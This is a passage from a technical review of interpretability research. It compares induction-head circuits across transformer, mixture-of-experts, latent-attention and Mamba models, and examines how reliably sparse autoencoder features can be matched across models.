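Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in two-layer models with attention but no MLPs. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then proposed that these heads provide most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by how much lower the model's loss (its prediction error) was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

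"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. Neither happened in the one-layer model. The timing held for both small and large models, but it is only a correlation, and something else that changed in the same window could have produced the improvement.

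The causal evidence comes from two other experiments. In one, Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that each key could include part of the key from the position before:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁, where the model learns a value of s between 0 and 1

This change supplies what a previous-token head would otherwise provide. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In the other experiment, Olsson and colleagues ablated heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads clearly reduced in-context learning, but they considered the evidence that these heads accounted for most of it only suggestive.

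"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" did not ablate heads in its largest models, partly because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model. Its evidence for those models was that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, along with some examples of what individual heads did. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head also attended to the matching word when a text repeated a sentence in another language. Another matched abstract categories. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, and not to "grey bird". These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them. The paper rated its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong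 and causal in small attention-only models, and as correlational in large ones.

### Heads that share keys and values

While a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having groups of heads share keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 heads per layer but only 4 sets of keys and values, so each set serves 7 heads. Each head still has its own queries, so one head in a group can attend to the previous token while the others attend to something else.

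In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He removed heads one after another until the model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The tasks were repeating random tokens, the John-and-Mary task from earlier sections, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. The table shows how many heads he had to remove.

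| Model | Induction | John and Mary | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | no circuit found | 5 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 2 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 3 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is. He notes that most deployed frontier models share keys and values in some way, so if he is right, many new models could be easier to interpret than Pythia.

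Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed fewer removals than the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Shared keys and values might be the reason, but the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh says that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

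It's also unclear whether one removal silences the same number of heads in both families. Venkatesh describes ablation as zeroing values, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B six heads share each set of values. If removing a set silences all six, six removals could silence up to 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B.

The results for the other two tasks have a more serious problem. In the two larger Qwen models, the single head that mattered was in layer 0, the first layer. Venkatesh interprets this as the whole circuit moving to the start of the network. But later layers may depend on that head's output for nearly everything, in which case removing it would ruin performance on any task. As a control, he removed a random head from the middle of the network, which did no harm, but this does not test whether layer-0 heads are special.

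In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ran a more suitable control on a different model, OLMo 1B, using tasks such as continuing the days of the week. Removing five layer-0 heads with the expected attention pattern cut accuracy from 80.5% to zero. Removing five other layer-0 heads chosen at random cut it by 57.5 points on average. If Qwen2.5 is similar, a layer-0 head could appear to be the circuit for almost any task, and it is suspicious that layer 0 ranked highest for two tasks as different as tracking names and recalling capitals. The induction figures are less open to this objection because Venkatesh scored those heads partly by whether they attended to the right earlier token.

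### Experts and compressed keys

A mixture-of-experts model has the same kind of attention heads as an ordinary transformer but different MLPs. It would therefore be surprising if induction heads disappeared, though they do have to work with those different MLPs. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested this on the same three models as in his other work: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight per token.

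He gave each model 2,000 sequences that each contained a random pair of tokens once and ended by repeating the first token of the pair. He identified three induction heads in Pythia, three in OLMo and four in OLMoE, using the same attention threshold as in his study of circuit formation. Removing all of a model's induction heads together reduced accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25% in Pythia, from 1% to 0.05% in OLMo, and from 4.8% to zero in OLMoE.

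Accuracy was very low to begin with, so these figures measure the loss of a weak ability on an artificial task. The random control was also poor in OLMoE, where removing four other heads from the same layers cut accuracy to 1.3%. A test on ordinary web text is more convincing. Where the next word had appeared earlier in the text, removing OLMoE's induction heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

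Xu also removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each model. Induction fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.3% in OLMoE. All three models therefore seem to share the same two-step mechanism, not just heads with similar attention patterns.

Xu says in summary that every model he tested has a causally necessary circuit of three to six heads, although his own figures reach 11 heads in Pythia 410M. In Pythia 1B, three heads accounted for 94% of the effect, but accuracy fell to exactly zero only after he removed 11. In OLMo, two heads accounted for nearly all of the effect.

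These results are hard to reconcile with those of Venkatesh, who needed 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B and found no induction circuit in Pythia-160M. Xu found that removing two heads from Pythia-160M cut induction from 4.7% to 0.05%. The 1B and 1.4B models differ, and so do the measures. Xu counted how often the model's top guess was right, which can fall to zero while the model still gives the right token a raised probability. Venkatesh measured loss, which reflects that probability. How concentrated a circuit looks therefore depends on the measure as well as the model. Small circuits also occur without grouped-query attention.

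DeepSeek's models make a larger change to attention. In multi-head latent attention, each layer first compresses the stream x into a short vector c and stores only that, together with some information about position. It then computes the keys and values for each head h from c:

c = W_D x, kₕ = W_UKʰ c, vₕ = W_UVʰ c

(The model also rescales c.) A separate part of each key carries position and bypasses the compression. All the heads in a layer therefore have to get the content of earlier tokens from the same compressed summary.

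*Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) examined how this affects heads by training a 114-million-parameter model with 24 layers of eight heads, in which c has 128 numbers and the stream has 512. A simple classifier could identify tokens that referred to a story character about as well from c as from the full stream, but c contained little information about position. This separation of content from position suits induction, because the previous-token head mainly needs position and the induction head mainly needs content.

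S and colleagues found strong previous-token heads in layers 2, 3 and 10, and five induction heads, all in layer 12. They suggest that the shared summary makes it efficient for induction heads to be in one layer. This would be a real difference from the 1B models Xu studied, where induction circuits were spread over two to four layers. However, S and colleagues trained only one copy of their model, had no matching model with ordinary attention to compare it with, and did not remove any heads. The induction heads were also weak, scoring 0.19 to 0.25, while the best previous-token heads scored 0.97 on the same scale. DeepSeek-V3 is over 5,800 times larger than their model. Their results show that induction-like attention can form under this design, but not that DeepSeek's own models depend on it or have it in one layer.

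### Induction without attention heads

Mamba, a design from 2023, has no attention heads at all. It reads text from left to right and keeps a running summary, or state, in each layer. It doesn't store a key and a value for each earlier token, so it has to put anything it will need later into the state. At each position i, a layer updates its state h as follows:

hᵢ = F_a(cᵢ) ∘ hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ)

Here, cᵢ is the current input, which a short convolution produces by mixing the current token with the three tokens before it. F_a determines how much of each part of the old state to keep, F_b determines what to add, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry.

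Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for the mechanism behind induction in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They ran the model on sequences like "Ada Lovelace met Ada" and on versions with a different second word. They then swapped activations from one run into the other, one place at a time, to see which swaps made the model less likely to predict the right word. Swapping the state of layer 17 had by far the largest effect. Within that layer, the crucial input came at the position after the pair ("met"), where the convolution had combined "Ada" and "Lovelace". The layer stored this combination in its state, and the model used it to retrieve "Lovelace" when "Ada" came up again.

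Mamba implements the same algorithm with different components. The convolution does the job of the previous-token head, and the state does the job of the stored keys and values. However, a transformer records the link between the two words at "Lovelace", whereas Mamba records it one position later. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in an early look at the John-and-Mary task and don't know why it happens. Their comparison with transformers is qualitative, and they examined the circuit in only one small model. It's still the strongest evidence that induction reflects something about predicting text, and not just the transformer architecture.

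### How much depends on induction heads

People usually care about in-context learning because it lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, a prompt might list "hot: cold" and "tall: short" and end with "fast:", where the right answer is "slow". Plain induction would not help here, because "slow" does not appear earlier in the prompt.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified another kind of head that contributes to this ability. Averaging the outputs of certain heads over many prompts for the same task gives a vector that represents the task. Adding this function vector to the stream makes the model perform the task even without useful examples. In GPT-J, these heads attended to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but some did not behave as induction heads on random repeated tokens.

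Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To measure how strongly a head acts as a function-vector head, they took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output over prompts with the correct answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

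Few heads were in the top 2% for both function vectors and induction. Seven models had no overlap, and the others had 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads reduced it a lot, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest Pythia model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

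This does not contradict what Olsson and colleagues measured. Their measure compares loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. Using it, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Induction heads help a model use repetition in a long text, but the further idea that they are the main mechanism for learning a task from examples does not hold in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt take the shift with size as evidence against strong versions of the universality hypothesis. The largest models they studied have 7 billion parameters, so their results do not show how the balance changes in models larger than that.

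Some function-vector heads may develop from induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training that later declined, while no heads changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. The two kinds may also overlap. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue an abstract pattern instead of repeating particular tokens, and finds that their outputs can be thought of as function vectors.

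A model can also have clear induction heads without depending on them much. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and others on natural text with added snippets in which 20 random tokens appeared twice. The snippets were frequent at first and tapered off by the end of training. Models of the same size used the same amount of training compute.

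In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers when the training text included repeated snippets, but the models did not get consistently better at learning from examples. Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction head from every layer and tested the models on short tasks with ten examples, such as capitalising a word. From smallest to largest, the models trained on natural text lost 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5% of their scores, while those trained with repeated snippets lost 4.9%, 10.3% and 14.5%. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced several redundant heads, so no single one was essential. The comparison is noisiest for the smallest models, where removing random heads from the natural-text model raised its score by 17%.

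Part of these losses may come from heads that also act as function-vector heads, which Sabry and Belz did not spare. The losses therefore may not conflict with the near-zero effect that Yin and Steinhardt found in larger models.

Their models also partly test Venkatesh's explanation, because they use grouped-query attention, like Qwen2.5, but were trained on the Pile, the same collection of text as Pythia. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text, removing 30 heads, one from each layer, lowered the score by about a fifth. Sharing keys and values evidently doesn't make all of a model's in-context learning depend on one or two induction heads. But the tasks were different from Venkatesh's, so this doesn't settle whether sharing concentrates simple copying in a few heads.

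### One task in three models

Induction is a simple operation that helps with almost any text. Models have more ways to do tasks that combine several operations, and the John-and-Mary task is the most studied example. In the original analysis of GPT-2, the heads that copy "Mary" are called name-movers, and those that steer attention away from "John" are called S-inhibition heads. Previous-token heads and induction heads help detect that "John" is repeated.

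In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu looked for all four kinds of head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE and removed each kind separately. Before removal, the models' accuracies were 90.4%, 87.8% and 58.6%, respectively. OLMoE's accuracy was lower mainly because its top prediction was often a word that was neither name, but it ranked Mary above John in 99.6% of sentences. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after each removal.

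| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depended most on a different kind of head. All three models had induction heads, but these made almost no difference to this task. Removing the previous-token heads in Pythia had the largest effect. This was not just general damage, because removing the same heads did not change Pythia's accuracy at completing a date range with a later year.

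Tigges and colleagues found much the same John-and-Mary algorithm in Pythia models of different sizes, so the contrast with Xu's results suggests that circuits vary more between families than within one. But Xu had only one training run of each model. An OLMo trained from another seed might depend on name-movers, in which case the differences would not be due to family.

The models may also have more in common than the table suggests, because a ranking by accuracy after separate removals can miss what some heads contribute. Pythia's name-movers do contribute, but the model can manage without them as long as the other heads are intact. Removing them alone slightly improved accuracy, while removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 53 points, 20 more than removing the S-inhibition heads alone, and made the model prefer "John". In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads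 hardly changed accuracy but cut the average lead of "Mary" over "John" from 3.95 to 0.95 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities).

Xu found similar variety in other tasks. Pythia, OLMoE and OLMo were all 99.6% accurate at completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Xu then removed the five heads in each model that attended most strongly from the end of the sentence to "32". Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo, although OLMo became less confident.

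In another task, the models read where two people live and then had to complete a sentence about one of them. In Pythia, finding heads by their attention pattern mostly selected the wrong ones. Removing the five heads that seemed to look up the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of them were mainly attention sinks, which were apparently interfering with the task. Removing the corresponding heads in OLMo lowered accuracy by 27 points.

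Xu found that previous-token heads mattered most in OLMoE for three of the four tasks he tested, and he suggests that circuits in mixture-of-experts models are generally built on these heads. He bases this on one model, and Pythia, which has no experts, depended on previous-token heads even more heavily for the John-and-Mary task.

### Facts and numbers

The families seem to differ most in factual recall, with one head removed in every Qwen2.5 model and 50 to 135 in Pythia. Earlier research found that models store facts mostly in MLPs in the middle and later layers, and that attention heads carry information about the subject to the end of the sentence. Removing heads therefore tests how a fact reaches the answer rather than where the model stores it.

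The table's factual recall figures come from the facts that all three models in a family got right (84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5). Venkatesh also tested each model on every fact it knew from a list of 493. For Pythia-6.9B, the number of removals dropped from 93 to 4, and removing layer 16 alone eliminated its accuracy. So a model without shared keys and values can also have a bottleneck, depending on the facts tested. The Pythia models completed sentences while the Qwen models answered questions, which might also have affected the results.

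In Qwen2.5, removing one head was enough with either set of facts, and Venkatesh argues that this stability would make such models easier to monitor. But in the two larger models, the removed head is again in layer 0, where removal may cut off input that the rest of the model needs. Removing all of layer 0 lowered accuracy by 97% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 93% in the 7-billion-parameter one, but by only 36% in the smallest. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. His paper gives both one and eight as the number of removals for the smallest model, so it's unclear whether the circuit itself becomes more concentrated between those sizes.

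*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how models from several families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, decide which of two numbers is larger. The circuit was highly consistent across Qwen models of different sizes and designs, with a few attention heads writing the relevant signal into the residual stream. In the other families, that information appeared much earlier in the network and was spread over many components. This supports the idea that Qwen models have unusually concentrated circuits, but not necessarily Venkatesh's explanation for it. Sharing keys and values is now common, and if any of the other families do it too, something else must distinguish Qwen.

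### What to expect in a new model

Someone examining a new open-weight model can reasonably expect to find induction. Researchers have found it in models with ordinary and grouped-query attention, in mixture-of-experts models and in Mamba, and have found tentative signs of it in models with latent attention. In transformers, the previous-token heads should also be in earlier layers than the induction heads that depend on them, because the mechanism requires that order.

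These heads aren't in the same layers in every model. OLMo's induction heads are in layers 2, 4 and 12, and Pythia 1B's are in layers 4 and 7. Xu also trained six copies of a 51-million-parameter model to retrieve a codeword from earlier in a text. The main heads were in layer 0 in one copy and mostly in layers 5 to 7 in the other five. Training an existing model further changes the heads less than training a new one does. A version of GPT-2 kept the same five induction heads when its training continued on a different collection of web text.

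The number of heads that jointly perform a task is also hard to predict. It varies between model families, but estimates for similar Pythia models differ so much that no one has yet shown which design choice, if any, determines it.

A head's importance for a given task carries over least well. Even where induction heads exist, they may matter a lot for repetition, little for learning from examples and hardly at all for the John-and-Mary task. So when a head in a new model has a familiar attention pattern, an ablation is still needed to test whether the head matters for the task. Most of these studies removed heads only from models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the causal evidence comes mainly from models far smaller than the largest in use.

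## Matching features across models

A model's designers choose how many attention heads it has, but not how many features it has or which directions represent them. Researchers can therefore list the heads easily but have to extract the features before comparing them. They mostly use sparse autoencoders for this, so the number of features two models appear to share depends on the autoencoders as well as on the models.

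### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector x at one layer and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines how active the latent is, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which is the direction it adds:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

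ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either inactive or active to some positive degree. Training adjusts the vectors to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity, which leaves most latents at zero on any given token. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Researchers then usually have a language model read the passages that most activate a latent and write a short description of it. They can score the description by how well it predicts the latent's activity on new passages.

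Latents are numbered arbitrarily, as attention heads are, so latent 411 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 411 in another. Researchers also can't directly compare decoder vectors from different models, because the vectors may have different numbers of dimensions and the axes of each model's residual stream are arbitrary. They can instead run the same text through both models and pair latents that are active on the same tokens.

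### Matching by activity

Wang and colleagues, who found the induction circuit in Mamba, also compared Mamba's features with those of Pythia-160M, which uses the same tokenizer and was trained on the same text. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each layer of each model and ran 1 million tokens through both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent, in any layer, whose activity correlated most closely with it.

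On average, a Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent was 0.74, and for more than 30% of Pythia's latents it was above 0.95. Matching latents tended to be at the same relative depth, so a latent from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its best match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. The same procedure found almost no similarity between individual neurons.

Wang and colleagues ran two more comparisons to help interpret the 0.74. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than retraining did. Even with the same model, the average was 0.19 short of a perfect match, so nearly three-quarters of the shortfall between Pythia and Mamba cannot be due to differences between the models.

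The best-matched latents were mostly simple ones that respond to a particular letter, prefix or punctuation mark. They may reflect the shared tokenizer as much as what the models learned about language. For more complex latents, the correlation was usually between 0.3 and 0.8, often because two latents had the same theme but were most active on different examples of it. A correlation in this range is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing from one of the models.

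Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents in a similar way across models of different sizes and versions. Their method also requires a shared tokenizer, so they mainly compared closely related models, such as Gemma 1 and Gemma 2. They discarded pairs that were most active on punctuation or blank space, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs, with most comparisons between 10% and 30%, but it left 7% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B.

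These percentages don't measure how many features the models have in common. The filters are strict, and Lan and colleagues used at most 30,000 tokens of text in their main comparisons, so many rare latents would hardly have been active. In the Llama comparison, they used only 10,000 tokens, and one dictionary was twice the size of the other and of a different type. The low figure for two successive releases from one developer may be due more to differences between the dictionaries than to differences between the models.

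The researchers' main claim is that the surviving latents are arranged similarly relative to one another in different models. Between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the arrangements had a similarity of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect alignment after allowing for differences in axes. Randomly re-paired latents scored 0.009. Comparing the distances between latents gave a much lower score of 0.195, although random pairs also scored close to zero. Related latents often matched well as a group. For example, 24 latents for emotions in two Pythia models scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs.

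### Two dictionaries for one model

When a latent has no match in the other model, the two models may differ, or the autoencoders may have divided the same information differently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the second possibility by keeping the model fixed. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights.

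Since both dictionaries described the same activations, Paulo and Belrose could compare the vectors directly. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm paired the latents one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine dictionaries for the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the others.

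Unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and this description predicted its activity well (0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1). Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other dictionary was about 0.1. A researcher with only the second dictionary could have concluded that the model had no such feature.

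Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older type of autoencoder, which uses an activity penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used this type with smaller dictionaries and reported that over 90% of latents were shared. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. They also learned that Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Studies that match latents between layers of those models may therefore overstate the agreement.

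More training can greatly increase the share of an autoencoder's latents that match another's, even when it barely improves reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. With BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, the 5-million-token autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents had a match in the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

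When a latent only needed to have the same partner in both pairings, with no minimum similarity, the figures were 67% and 83%. Some poor matches pass this looser test. In one, from another type of autoencoder, the first latent responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, to see which latents reappeared. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the dictionaries were half the size of the Pythia ones and only the decoder vectors had to match. Few latents were near the average; many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost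 none.

The unstable latents had less influence on the model's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the unstable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, which more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

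Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run. Similarly, any position on a map can be given as distances north and east or as distances north-east and north-west. Li and colleagues had noticed the same thing in vision networks, where groups of units matched better than single units. A failed match between latents may therefore only mean that two autoencoders represent the same information along different axes.

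These results don't fully agree with those of Wang and colleagues. Latents for punctuation marks and parts of words were among Wang and colleagues' best matches between Pythia and Mamba, but they were common among the unstable latents in GPT-2. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues matched latents by activity, while Gerasimov and colleagues matched them by direction.

### What counts as the same latent

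In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compared three tests for matching latents: whether their decoder vectors point the same way, whether they are active on the same tokens, and whether removing them changes the model's output in the same way. They proved that the first two tests can disagree completely, even in dictionaries that reconstruct activations perfectly. Two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together.

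For the third test, they considered the simplified case in which the output depends linearly on the activations. If J is the matrix that converts a change in activations into a change in output, then for latents j and k

causal similarity = activity similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

where cos is the cosine similarity. Since a cosine is never more than 1, two latents cannot be more alike in their effects than in their activity. But they can be active on exactly the same tokens and have quite different effects, so a match in activity is not enough to show that two latents do the same job.

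Pairing latents one to one also misses matches when one dictionary splits a latent that another keeps whole. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for parents, and another has separate latents for "mom" and "dad" that are never active together and each account for half of the parent latent's squared activity. Together they reproduce the parent latent's activity exactly, but each has an activity similarity of only √½, or about 0.71, with it. A one-to-one method would match one of them to the parent latent and leave the other unmatched.

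Suvorikova and colleagues instead allow partial matches, using a method called optimal transport. They treat each latent as a pile of earth whose size is its average squared activity, and look for the way to turn one dictionary's piles into the other's with the least work. Moving earth takes less work between latents that are active on the same tokens. In two dictionaries for a tiny story-writing model, they found a pair of latents that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method moved 98.75% of the first latent's pile to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's pile. The second latent therefore covered nearly everything the first did, and much more.

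They also measured which latents caused the mismatch between dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a third small model. The most active latents held about half of the squared activity but accounted for 16% to 29% of the mismatch, while the least active held about 10% but accounted for 28% to 40%. This fits the finding that unstable latents in GPT-2 matter less for prediction. Counting unmatched latents therefore exaggerates how much two dictionaries differ.

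### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train one dictionary on several models at once, so that the latents correspond from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) did this with four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters from different developers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models have different tokenizers, so one might store "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". Ognev and colleagues therefore cut each text into the shortest stretches that end at a token boundary in all four models, and used the activations at the last token of each stretch.

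Each model m has its own encoder Wₘ and decoder, but all of them use the same 32,768 latents. For activations xₘ, the encoder gives a list of latent activities:

aₘ = ReLU(Wₘxₘ + bₘ)

The autoencoder then selects 128 latents for all four models together, by taking the largest entries of

a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖

Dividing by the length ‖aₘ‖ stops a model with large activations from dominating the selection. Each decoder learns to reconstruct its own model's activations from that model's latents and from every other model's latents after rescaling. Training on the other models' latents pushes latent 411 to have the same meaning in all four models.

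In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model determines the selection. This lets researchers later use the dictionary with one model alone, a mode Ognev and colleagues call solo selection. In this mode, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average. Separate dictionaries trained for each model explained 83.1%, so the shared one explained 96.6% as much variance as they did.

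With the shared dictionary, a latent's activity in one model had a median correlation of 0.785 with its activity in another. When the researchers trained separate dictionaries and matched each latent with its best partner, the median was 0.428. The same matching gave 0.77 for two Qwen3 dictionaries that differed only in seed. In this experiment, changing the model lowered the correlation far more than changing the autoencoder's seed did, whereas Wang and colleagues had found the opposite. The difference may arise because their two models had the same training text and tokenizer, while these four come from different developers.

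### Agreement that training creates

A high correlation in a shared dictionary can be partly an artefact of selecting latents jointly. If one selection applies to every model, the same latents are active in all of them, which by itself raises the correlations. For SPARC, an earlier method designed to always select latents jointly, the median correlation was 0.937 with joint selection but zero when each model selected its own latents. For SharedSAE, it fell only from 0.901 to 0.785. When each model selected its own, all four SharedSAE models had on average 59 of their 128 latents in common at a given position in the text, compared with about 3 by chance. Those common latents alone explained 72.5% of the variance.

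Solo selection removes the agreement that comes from using a single list of latents, but the encoders had still been trained to produce activities from which the other models' decoders could reconstruct those models' activations. In an earlier version, dropping that requirement lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Ognev and colleagues also compared the arrangement of the decoder vectors, which doesn't depend on selection. That similarity was weaker, at 0.34, but still above the 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

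Researchers can get agreement of 0.785 if they train for it, compared with 0.428 if they don't. The lower figure probably understates how much the models share, because separately trained dictionaries disagree somewhat even when they are trained on the same model.

### Reusing descriptions and adding models

Training did not optimise for the latents' meanings, so descriptions provide a more independent test. Ognev and colleagues generated descriptions of each latent from the passages where it was most active, in either one model or all four, then scored how clearly each description picked out the latent's activity in each model. When each latent got a single description for all four models, only 10.6% of description-model pairs had a clarity of at least 0.9. The figures for separate dictionaries were similarly low, at 4.1% to 10.2%.

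Of these single descriptions, 17.2% reached a clarity of 0.9 in at least one model, and this group's average clarity across the models was 0.85. Across all the descriptions, clarity scores had a correlation of 0.93 between models. But scores for whether a latent influences the output as its description suggests had a correlation of only 0.37. So a description written for one model often fits the same latent in another, but it is a less reliable guide to the effect of steering with that latent. In a set of examples, though, steering the same latent moved all four models towards the same concept.

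Ognev and colleagues then attached new models to the frozen dictionary by training only an encoder and decoder for each. They left out each of the four models in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three and attached the fourth. With solo selection, the frozen dictionary explained about 98% as much of the attached model's variance as that model's own separate dictionary did. The attached model's latents also correlated with the other models' as strongly as if it had been included in the original training.

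The shared dictionary worked about as well for other models. It slightly outperformed the separate dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat-trained version of a model already in the dictionary, and Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from another developer. For Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three of every four blocks, it reached 97% of the separate dictionary's performance, but less than half if Qwen's own activations never determined the selection during training.

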